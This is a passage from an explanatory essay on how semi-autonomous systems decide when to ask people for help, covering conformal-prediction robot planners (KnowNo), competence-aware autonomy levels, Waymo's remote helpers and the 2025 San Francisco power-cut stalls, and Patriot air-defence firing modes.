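4. The program gives each example a score, which is 1 minus the confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer.
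5. The program sorts the scores and picks a threshold t. With N examples and an error target ε, t is the kth smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
6. When a new request arrives, the program repeats steps 2 and 3 and keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − t.
7. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

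Step 3 uses letters because a model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive pieces, so a long option would score badly just for being long. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences in a test with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked every time, compared with 79% of the time with letters.

With 19 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.8, the program keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. For the request about the bowl, the model might give 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal one, and 0.15 to the other three options together. Only the two bowls reach 0.2, so the robot asks which one to use. If the speaker had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given that option 0.92, and the robot would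 have gone ahead without asking.

The new request has a score too, although nobody can compute it without knowing the right answer. If the new case and the 19 old ones come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is therefore 18/20, or 90%. Whenever it is, the right option passes the threshold and stays in the set, so the target holds.

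This argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. If the model is often confidently wrong, some right answers in the calibration set will have very low confidence. That raises t, so more options are kept and the robot asks more questions. An inaccurate p makes the cost rule fail without warning, but here it mostly takes up more of the owner's time.

For a 10% error target, the calibration set needs at least nine cases. With fewer, the formula would require a rank higher than the number of scores, and the robot would have to ask every time. Nineteen cases are enough for the formula, but the 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 that people might have collected. About 8% of those sets would give a threshold that includes the right option less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and made the threshold stricter, to be 99% sure of meeting the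 target with the set they had. Labelling took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for longer tasks.

A robot that is right 90% of the time at each of five independent steps completes only 59% of its tasks. For multi-step tasks, KnowNo therefore scores each calibration example as a whole, using the model's lowest confidence in the correct action at any step. The resulting threshold applies to the whole sequence.

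### What the guarantee leaves out

Ren and colleagues prove that, with these adjustments, the robot will complete at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks. The proof assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration set, that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the robot can carry out the action it chooses.

Even then, the guarantee holds on average across tasks, not for each request. In one test, somebody asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer without saying which one. The program kept only the top drawer as an option and acted without asking. The person did want that drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. Somebody who wanted the middle drawer could have got the wrong one, and that mistake would have counted towards the permitted share of errors.

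The guarantee also doesn't account for how bad an error is. Under a 10% target, a fire in the microwave counts the same as a can in the wrong drawer, whereas the two would count very differently under the cost rule. A designer could calibrate risky tasks separately with a stricter target, but a 1% target would need at least 99 cases of such tasks.

### The experiments of 2023

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM 2, a Google language model. In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls, with a target success rate of 85%. The robot asked for help with 18% of requests that used an unusual word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and with 69% of requests that gave a vague position, such as "next to the green bowl".

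Three tests used real robots. In the smallest, a two-armed robot received only ambiguous requests, such as to pass somebody a mango without being told which side the person was on. It asked for help in nine of its ten trials and succeeded in nine. In another test, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the model had access to, with a target of 75%. In the third, a mobile robot did jobs in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The researchers also ran the food and kitchen tests with a comparison method, which added options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passed a limit tuned to give the same rate of correct plans.

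| Test and method | Plan was right | Task succeeded | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Toy food, comparison method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Toy food, no questions | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, comparison method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no questions | 62% | 51% | None |

KnowNo chose the right plan about as often as intended, while asking fewer questions than the comparison method. In the kitchen, the robot succeeded less often than it chose the right plan because its movements, which the guarantee doesn't cover, worked only about 86% of the time.

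The robot still asked many questions, partly because the researchers filled the tests with ambiguous requests. The rates therefore don't predict how often it would interrupt people in an ordinary home, but they do show that a robot can meet its target while leaving many of the decisions to a person.

The researchers also tried GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that tended to favour the last two letters whatever they stood for. Like PaLM 2, it chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it had to ask in 86% of the kitchen tasks, compared with 67% for PaLM 2. The robot vacuum cleaners needed about the same supervision whether or not they could plan, but here a model that is worse at choosing makes the robot less autonomous, because the designers fixed the error rate and let the number of questions vary.

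### Fewer questions, and different ones

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, places KnowNo in a line of robot planners that began by combining a language model's scores with estimates of what the robot could physically do. KnowNo added a statistical rule for when to ask, and several later systems keep that rule but change other parts of the process.

One approach is to train the language model further so that fewer options remain after the conformal step, as *CoFineLLM* (2025) does. In its experiments, this led to smaller sets and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with.

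Another option is to send the doubtful cases to a second model. *DROM* (2026) uses a small, fast program to match requests to a robot's skills, and passes a request to a large language model when the set of matching skills is empty or has more than one option. In a test of 750 requests, 520 went to the larger model, which classified about 75% of them correctly. This saves the person's time, but the larger model is a poor helper, with q = 0.25. By the cost rule, it is worth consulting only when the first program's chance of error is above 25%, even if the cost of consulting it is zero.

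Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) address KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned model predicts the result of each. A second model, which can interpret images, describes the results in words and judges which fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm by remote control, and a learning program uses the correction to improve later movements.

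The new method separates doubt about what an instruction means, which a person can settle in a few words, from doubt about how to do a task, such as fitting a peg into a hole, which calls for teaching the robot. In the peg test, people had to intervene in 5% of the robot's steps with the new method, compared with 6% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 26% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. The measure somewhat favours the new method because it counts a whole question and answer as one step. Stepping in at will also required the person to watch all the time.

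### Planning with the person's help in mind

KnowNo decides whether to ask at each step, but it does not plan ahead for the person's answer. Zilberstein argues in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2015) that planning should take people into account. He calls a system semi-autonomous if it can work alone under some conditions but may need a person's help to reach its goal. By this definition, most machines that people call autonomous are semi-autonomous.

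Zilberstein distinguishes systems whose plans leave people out from systems whose plans include them. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner can't climb stairs, and its program doesn't account for the fact that its owner could carry it up. A vacuum cleaner whose plans included its owner could finish the ground floor, text the owner to ask to be carried upstairs, and wait.

Waiting is safe for a vacuum cleaner but not for every machine. Zilberstein calls a situation a dead end if the system can no longer reach its goal even with a person's help. He calls a system strong if its plans include people and it always avoids dead ends, assuming somebody eventually responds. For example, a cooking robot with oil heating on the stove might need to ask whether to add onions. If it waits with the heat on, a slow answer could start a fire. A strong system would turn the heat off first. Zilberstein suggests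 that planners should first avoid dead ends and then minimize the cost of reaching the goal.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, go further and have the machine plan how much autonomy to use. For every action, the planner also chooses one of four levels:

- **No autonomy:** a person performs the action.
- **Verified autonomy:** the machine waits for approval before it acts.
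- **Supervised autonomy:** the machine acts while a person watches and can override it.
- **Unsupervised autonomy:** the machine acts with nobody involved.

The second level puts the human in the loop, and the third puts the human on the loop. The planner looks for the way to the goal that takes the least time and effort, including the person's effort. Suppose a delivery robot can take a two-minute route through a door that it needs approval to open, or a four-minute route with no door. If a request for approval counts as three minutes, the route through the door totals five minutes, so the four-minute route is better.

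The planner can't give itself more freedom without permission. A separate table, the autonomy profile, lists which levels of autonomy people allow for each action in each situation. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), a follow-up, requires that the plan never use a level outside that list. If a higher level looks better, the machine has to ask before trying it. Basich and colleagues recommend strict limits at first wherever failure would have serious consequences. In a kitchen, the owner might soon let the robot load the dishwasher alone but still require it to get approval before putting anything in the microwave.

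The machine learns from each approval, refusal and override, using it to update its estimate of how the person will respond next time. Basich and colleagues tested a delivery robot on a simulated campus with road crossings and doors. It had the same start and destination on every trip and planned its own route between them. On the first trip, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By trip 150, after about 275 responses, it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised, left the rest to a person, and no longer asked for approval at all. The responses were simulated, so the experiment can't show how patient or consistent real people would be.

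The person's judgement also limits what the robot can learn. Basich and colleagues define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy for an action, given how the person actually responds. A robot that could open every door safely would still have low competence if its supervisor kept refusing. It is more worrying if the supervisor approves requests without looking, because the robot treats each approval as evidence that it needs less supervision. The complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues describe would then lead to more autonomy as well as worse checking.

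| Question | Kitchen robot with KnowNo | Competence-aware delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it, and when? | The person who made the request, when the robot asks | A person who approves, watches or takes over, depending on the level; nobody at the highest level |
| What variation does it cope with? | Unclear requests like those in the calibration set | Crossings and doors, as far as it can tell them apart |
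| Who deliberates? | The language model, about possible actions; the person, when several remain | The machine, about the route and the level of autonomy; the person, about particular actions |
| Which decisions stay with people? | The request, the error target, and the choice among remaining options | The destination, and permission for each new level |

### When the person is wrong, slow or away

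KnowNo's proof assumes that the owner never answers wrongly (q = 0). If the robot asks the owner about 67% of requests and the owner answers 2% of those wrongly, the failure rate rises by only about 1.3 percentage points at most. If the owner is distracted and answers 10% wrongly, it could rise by nearly 7 points, which is most of a 10% error allowance.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a robot to take the quality of help into account. The robot explores tunnels, and a remote operator can suggest where it should go next. From records of past missions, the program learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person stepped in. These predictions correspond roughly to p and q. The usual alternative is a fixed rule, such as an alert when the robot has moved less than four centimetres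 in twelve seconds. Jiang and colleagues report that their method led to more progress per alert and less work for operators than such a rule. It helped novices without making experts perform worse.

A correct answer can also come too late. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) reports that people took about 19 seconds on average to react to a robot's errors, with wide variation. After repeated errors, people disengaged in nearly half of the interactions, for instance by looking at their phones or walking away. They were reacting to errors, not questions, but a robot that needs an answer within a few seconds probably shouldn't count on getting one. If nobody is home, the robot has no one to ask and needs a safe way to wait or give up.

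### When the home changes

The argument about ranks fails if new requests differ from the calibration cases. A robot calibrated in a kitchen with two drawers may move to one with twelve, or its owner's parents may come to stay and use different words for things. The threshold stays the same, but nobody knows what error rate it now gives.

*Pause and Reflect* (2026) measured the effect in language models answering reasoning questions. When the researchers calibrated on easier questions and tested on harder ones, two of the models made errors at several times the target rate. Recalibrating on 25 labelled questions from the harder set brought the error back under control in every case, though the models then answered fewer questions. This suggests that a household could recalibrate the threshold in an evening, if somebody notices the problem.

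*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested alarms that predict when a robot is about to fail. On new kinds of task, the method's guarantee no longer strictly applied, but it still met its targets more often than two conformal methods did. It also set no alarm threshold when the data could not support the target. This is useful because a robot without a valid threshold can go back to asking every time.

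### When the right option is missing

The option "not listed here" protects against some gaps in the model's list. If it passes the confidence threshold along with other options, the robot asks, and the person can name an action the model never proposed. This works only if the model assigns "not listed here" enough confidence. If the model assigns high confidence to a wrong action, that action may be the only option that passes, and the robot will carry it out.

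Competence-aware systems have a similar weakness. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them, and has no way to tell the two kinds apart. Its supervisor correctly approves the push doors and refuses the others, but the answers look random to the robot. It settles on a cautious level for all doors, which is safe but wastes the supervisor's time on doors it could open alone.

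Errors in perception are harder to catch. Ren and colleagues use a separate program to recognise objects and list them for the language model. In the sorting test, this program often confused dark items such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so the researchers kept them out of the same scene. Items in a home are not kept apart this way. If the program misses the plastic bowl on the counter, the list contains only one bowl, and the request to put the bowl in the microwave no longer seems ambiguous. The language model can then be so confident that only one option remains, and the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

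## Driverless taxis that call people for help

A household robot can usually ask the person who gave the order, but a driverless taxi has no driver to ask, so operators employ people in distant offices to answer the cars' questions. Waymo is the leading company in the business, and its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had 3,000 cars and about 70 helpers on duty at any time. This works as long as only a few cars have questions at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars waited at dark junctions for helpers who could not keep up.

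### Who drives, and who takes over

The usual standard for classifying such cars is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE, an association of vehicle engineers, sets out six levels that differ in who drives and who is the fallback.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
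| 0 | No driving automation | A person | The same person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | A person, while the system either steers or controls the speed | The same person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls the speed, while a person watches the road and corrects it | The same person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, in certain conditions | A person who must be ready to take over |
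| 4 | High driving automation | The system, in certain conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

The "certain conditions" are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which engineers designed it. A Level 4 taxi might work only in one city and only when there is no snow.

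When a Level 4 system can't continue, it has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that leaves as little danger as possible, such as being parked at the roadside. At Level 3, a person is supposed to take over instead, and if that person doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane.

The levels describe what each party is supposed to do, not how well they do it. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 still has the driver's role. A higher level also does not mean better driving. A shuttle that drives slowly round a car park without relying on a person as a fallback is at Level 4, while a system that can handle a motorway but needs a driver to supervise it is at Level 2. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can change level during a trip. This fits the argument by Johnson and colleagues that autonomy depends on the task.

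SAE International lists "autonomous", "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic" as deprecated terms. It prefers "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. One good reason to be wary of "autonomous" is that it leaves unclear whether the car depends on people elsewhere. Waymo still calls its cars "fully autonomous", and most news reports use the same term.

The 2021 edition still appears to be current, though its wording may soon change. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith expects "minimal risk condition" to become "mitigated risk condition", a change he regrets in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for United Nations rules, already uses the new term.

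### Watching, driving and advising

People can back up an automated car in three ways, which news reports often confuse.

At Level 2, a driver sits in the car and has to notice problems without being prompted. Tesla sells a Level 2 system under the name "Full Self-Driving".

**A remote driver** steers and brakes from somewhere else, using pictures from the car. Any delay in the connection is dangerous because the driver is reacting to a scene that has already changed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. At 50 km/h, a car travels about four metres in that time.

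**A remote assistant** gives information or advice, and the car's own system does the driving. An industry consortium defines remote assistance as guidance without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC, 2023). The driverless truck company Aurora works this way. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

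According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a driverless car can use remote assistance and still be at Level 4, but it is at Level 3 if it depends on remote driving.

Remote assistance doesn't fit easily on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, on which the computer suggests and a person decides. When a helper suggests a path round an obstacle, the car decides whether to take it. But helpers also answer requests for confirmation, in which the car proposes an action and may wait for approval. May Mobility, another operator, writes in its letter to Senator Markey that its assistants can approve choices that would take a car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". A person who gives such approval is in the loop, even though the car does all the steering.

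Tesla's taxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, allow helpers to do more. In its letter of March 2026, Tesla explains that helpers can change a car's path, nudge it forward or back, and as a last resort drive it themselves. They can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can't drive it faster than 10 miles an hour (16 km/h). The purpose is to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for somebody to reach it.

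Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained helper move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 miles an hour, with the steering held at a fixed angle. Waymo classes this as assistance and reports that nobody had used it outside training. It is close to driving, though, because the helper decides when the car moves and roughly where it goes.

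### One request, from trigger to action

Suppose an obstacle blocks a Waymo car's lane. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, dated 17 February 2026, describes what happens next.

1. The car's software classes the situation as ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could go on confidently without an answer.
2. The request goes to a free helper who has passed the test for that kind of question. Easy questions include whether the car is clean or still has somebody in it. Finding a path round an obstacle is harder.
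3. The software keeps control of the car and keeps working on the problem. Waymo reports that the car settles the "vast majority" of requests before the helper has answered.
4. If the question is still open, the helper studies the scene and suggests a path.
5. The software checks the path against what the sensors detect. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it, and moved once the road was clear.
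6. The helper returns to the pool and takes a request from some other car.

A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and 250 milliseconds between a car and the centres abroad. The whole exchange, including the helper's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to pull over somewhere safe by itself.

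All this is Waymo's own account. The company also reports that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification organisation, audited the programme in 2025, spent several days at one of its centres, and found that the programme followed the consortium's guidance.

The check in step 5 can't catch every mistake. The car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself. Markey's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that examines transport accidents, into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A helper had given the car incorrect information, and the car acted on it. This case shows that the car can fail to reject bad advice, but not how often that happens. Household robots that follow KnowNo's rule for asking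 have the same weakness.

### How much help the cars use

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help. Markey asked seven operators in February 2026, and according to his office all seven refused to answer.

Waymo argues that people would learn little about its cars from the raw number of requests, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a fair objection, but it mostly doesn't apply to another figure Markey asked for, the proportion of requests that led to human input that changed the car's plan. Waymo declined to give that figure too, calling it a trade secret. It says only that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved.

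Waymo's published figures allow a rough upper limit on how much help its cars receive per trip. With 70 helpers on duty at all hours, there are 70 × 168 = 11,760 helper-hours in a week. The cars make about 400,000 paid trips a week and drive about 4 million miles (6.4 million km). If every helper were busy every minute, each trip would get an average of 106 seconds of help. The true figure must be lower, perhaps much lower, because helpers also wait for requests, deal with collisions and look after cars that have no passenger. So most of the driving on an average trip happens without a helper, but the limit is too loose to determine whether a car needs help on every trip or once a week.

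About half of Waymo's helpers work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. The most senior group, which handles collisions and talks to the police, is entirely in the United States. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that no other operator in Senator Markey's inquiry used helpers overseas. Waymo's helpers in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one, and Markey's office considers this a safety risk because the rules of the road differ. Waymo replies that it trains them in local American rules.

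Markey's office also objects to the longer delay when helpers are overseas, but this complaint seems weaker. An extra tenth of a second could matter a good deal to a remote driver, but it would hardly matter to someone who takes several seconds to answer a question, as long as the car can operate safely without help in the meantime.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

The average number of busy helpers follows from three quantities. If a fleet has N cars, each car sends r requests an hour, and a helper spends s hours on each, then on average

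busy helpers = N × r × s.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the fleet size. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 45 seconds, then N = 3,000, r = 0.5 and s = 45/3,600, so about 19 helpers are busy on average.

A company that employed exactly 19 helpers would often leave cars waiting, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. If requests are independent, the number of helpers needed at any moment varies around 19 with a standard deviation of about 4.3, the square root of the average. Thirty helpers would be enough more than 99% of the time.

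Independence also means that a larger fleet needs fewer helpers per car. With 30,000 cars, the average rises tenfold, to about 188, but the standard deviation rises only to about 14. About 223 helpers would give the same margin of safety as 30 did for the smaller fleet. That is only about seven and a half times the helpers for ten times the cars, because chance bunching matters less in a large pool.

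If something makes all 3,000 cars ask for help ten times as often, the average need again jumps to 188 helpers, but this time with no extra cars and no warning. Seventy helpers can give 5,600 answers an hour, but the cars send 15,000 requests, so the queue grows by more than 150 every minute. After ten minutes, nearly 1,600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait about 17 minutes.

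A problem affecting only part of the fleet can overload the helpers. Suppose 800 of the 3,000 cars are in a city that loses its power. The other 2,200 cars, running as usual, keep about 14 helpers busy, which leaves 56 for the city. Those 56 can keep up if each car there asks for help no more than about once every eleven minutes. A car that crosses a junction without working traffic lights every minute would exceed that rate if it asked for help at one junction in ten.

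The formula assumes that any helper can take any request, and that a car waiting for an answer does not hold up other cars. The second assumption fails on a crowded street, where a waiting car blocks the one behind it. The blocked car may then send its own request, so a queue of requests can lead to more requests.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are trained to do, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a helper that the car may cross. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, that the car then waits until a helper responds.

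For the first few hours this caused little trouble. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars crossed junctions and carried passengers much as usual. At about three, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about five, requests for confirmation rose far above their normal volume and answers came more slowly. Some cars stayed stopped at junctions. At about 5:55, Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back.

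Between noon and eleven at night, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, so this is not the number of cars that stalled, though several accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), reported it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo also says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

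Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days after the power cut, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This shows that the cars could handle a dark junction, at least most of the time. Waymo has not said how many of those crossings followed a helper's confirmation, so it is unclear how many the cars handled alone.

The stopped cars disrupted emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's staff and tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and police or firefighters moved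 two more. When Waymo's helpers fell behind, public emergency workers had to fill in, though they had not agreed to do so.

Observers disagreed about what had failed. The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) stressed the danger of cars losing contact with their helpers. Smith, writing soon afterwards, listed lost connections and poor handling of the queue as possible causes. Waymo's later account supports the queue explanation. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

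Koopman's distinction is useful, but the two are hard to separate. The software contained a rule that sent a question to a person and then waited. The rule was harmless while few cars used it at once, and whoever set the number of helpers had to guess how often cars would use it. Once many cars did so together, each question delayed the answers to all those behind it. In terms of the rule for when to ask, the burden of an interruption was no longer fixed, but the cars kept sending questions without accounting for the added delay.

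### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. It has since added a way to mark a whole region as having no power. Cars in that region receive this information and need fewer confirmations at dark signals. The company has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so its staff can react sooner.

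At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but could not give a number. The fire and emergency departments had recommended linking the cars' software to the city's "avoid the area" notices, but the representatives would not commit to doing so. Since July 2026, a state law has required operators to provide a telephone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds.

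Supervisors at the hearing were also angry that some of the helpers were in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference. He is probably right, since requests waited in a queue for several minutes, much longer than any delay in the connection. But the number of helpers did matter, because Waymo said there were more requests than they could promptly answer.

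The regional marking is the most important change because it addresses the cause of the surge. It gives the cars new information, which makes them somewhat more capable, and wider permission, since a car may now cross on its own judgement where it used to call for help. But if the software misjudges a dark junction, a helper is now less likely to catch the mistake, and every car in the region may make the same one.

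The change also addresses only one cause of simultaneous requests. An earthquake, a flood or a large street protest would raise different questions, which an alert for dark signals would do little to answer. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, says the episode shows a need to regulate how operators use remote help. The United States has no federal standard for this. In August 2026 the industry consortium issued voluntary guidance on training the helpers (AVSC, 2026).

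### Was it a safe stop?

A Level 4 car is meant to provide its own fallback, yet the cars in San Francisco waited in the road for a person. Smith argues that a car's level depends on what it does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is at Level 4, but if it merely pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

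These cars never handed the driving to a helper, so they had no human fallback of the sort that Level 3 requires, and nearly all of them eventually drove on. But they count as their own fallback only if stopping in the middle of a junction is good enough.

J3016 does little to rule that out. Stanford CIS (2022), an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, distinguishes the safest state a particular system can reach from the state one could reasonably expect any such car to reach in those surroundings. The standard's definition uses the first, so a less capable system has an easier test to pass. Smith wants to add a minimum, under which a car that stops at a junction would fail if a human driver could have crossed or pulled over.

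Smith's test is the better one for passengers and fire engines because it concerns what happens when no one answers. It also resembles Zilberstein's idea of a strong system, which makes itself safe before it waits for a person. By that standard, the cars should have cleared the junction before asking for help, or stayed out of the area.

### The empty driver's seat

The four questions have quite different answers for a car whose driver must keep watch and for a taxi with nobody at the wheel.

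| Question | Car with a driver at Level 2 | Waymo taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it, and when? | The driver, all the time | Nobody all the time; helpers when the car sends a request |
| What variation does it cope with? | Whatever the system can handle, with the driver correcting the rest | City traffic within its design domain, including dark signals, but not a wide power cut as it stood in December 2025 |
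| Who deliberates? | The machine, about steering and speed; the driver, about whether it is right | The machine, about nearly all of the driving; a helper, about some unclear situations |
| Which decisions stay with people? | The destination, and when to take over | The destination, some confirmations, and whether to suspend the service |

The taxi has far more autonomy than a Level 2 car, since one helper serves about 43 taxis on average, while each Level 2 car needs its own driver. But a passenger can't tell how autonomous the taxi is from the empty driver's seat, because the seat would also be empty if a helper confirmed every turn or somebody were steering from another building.

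Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million miles than human drivers have in the same areas. If that is right, it is strong evidence that the service is safe. The software is probably the main reason, because helpers answer too slowly to prevent a collision. But the cars had help available, so the figure doesn't show how much they can handle alone. To judge that, we would need to know how often they wait for an answer and how they behave when none comes.

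The fleet has grown since the power cut. *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that it has more than 4,000 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report from unnamed sources that the company wants 20,000. At the invented rates used above, a fleet of that size would keep 125 helpers busy on an ordinary day and 1,250 in a tenfold surge.

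Waymo expects its cars to need less and less help, and writes that its staffing will change accordingly. That is sensible for ordinary days. But if Waymo bases the number of helpers on the everyday rate of requests, it will have fewer of them as its cars improve, including on the day when thousands of cars meet the same unfamiliar problem at once. Those helpers will also have had less practice, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

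## Patriot air defence: a human veto with seconds to use it

A missile defence crew can't stop and wait for an answer, as a driverless taxi can, because the missile keeps coming. The US Army's Patriot system, in service since 1984, therefore has a mode in which it fires by itself unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries stopped Iraqi ballistic missiles before they could do any harm, but also shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing all three people on board.

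### From a radar track to a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where the crew sits. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how they work. He was then a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, and the paper gives his own views rather than the Army's. An engagement goes roughly like this:

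1. The radar detects an object, and the computer follows its position and speed. Operators call this record a track.
2. The computer classifies the track as, say, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. It goes by how the object flies and whether it answers an IFF query. IFF stands for "identification friend or foe", a system in which a friendly aircraft replies automatically to a coded radio signal.
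3. The crew compares the classification with whatever else it knows, and checks that the rules of engagement, the military's orders on when to fire, allow a shot.
4. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it.
5. The interceptor flies towards the target. The operator can still abort it on the way.

The two modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so automatic mode puts the human on the loop. Switching to automatic mode gives the battery more autonomy but does not make it any better at telling an aircraft from a missile.

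The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and identification is harder. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they work badly in unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army at first instructed crews not to use automatic mode. But in the Gulf War of 1991 crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. According to Hawley, the war left the Army trusting the mode far too much.

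### Ten seconds for a person

Some invented numbers show how little time a crew may have. If the radar detects a target at distance d, the target approaches at speed v, the computer needs a seconds to track and classify it, and the interceptor must leave b seconds before impact, the person has

d/v − a − b.

A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second and detected 30 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. If tracking takes 8 seconds and the interceptor must launch 12 seconds before impact, the operator has 10 seconds to decide. That could be enough to read the screen and repeat the IFF query, but a 15-second call to headquarters would be possible only if the radar had detected the missile at 35 kilometres or more. At 1,500 metres a second, a missile detected at 30 kilometres would leave the operator no time. If five missiles arrived together at 1,000 metres a second and one operator had to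 judge them in turn, there would be two seconds for each.

The choice of mode largely determines which mistake hesitation will cause. If the operator is still unsure when the ten seconds run out, the missile gets through in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the interceptor launches and the operator may have a few more seconds to abort it.

### The RAF Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the accident that followed.

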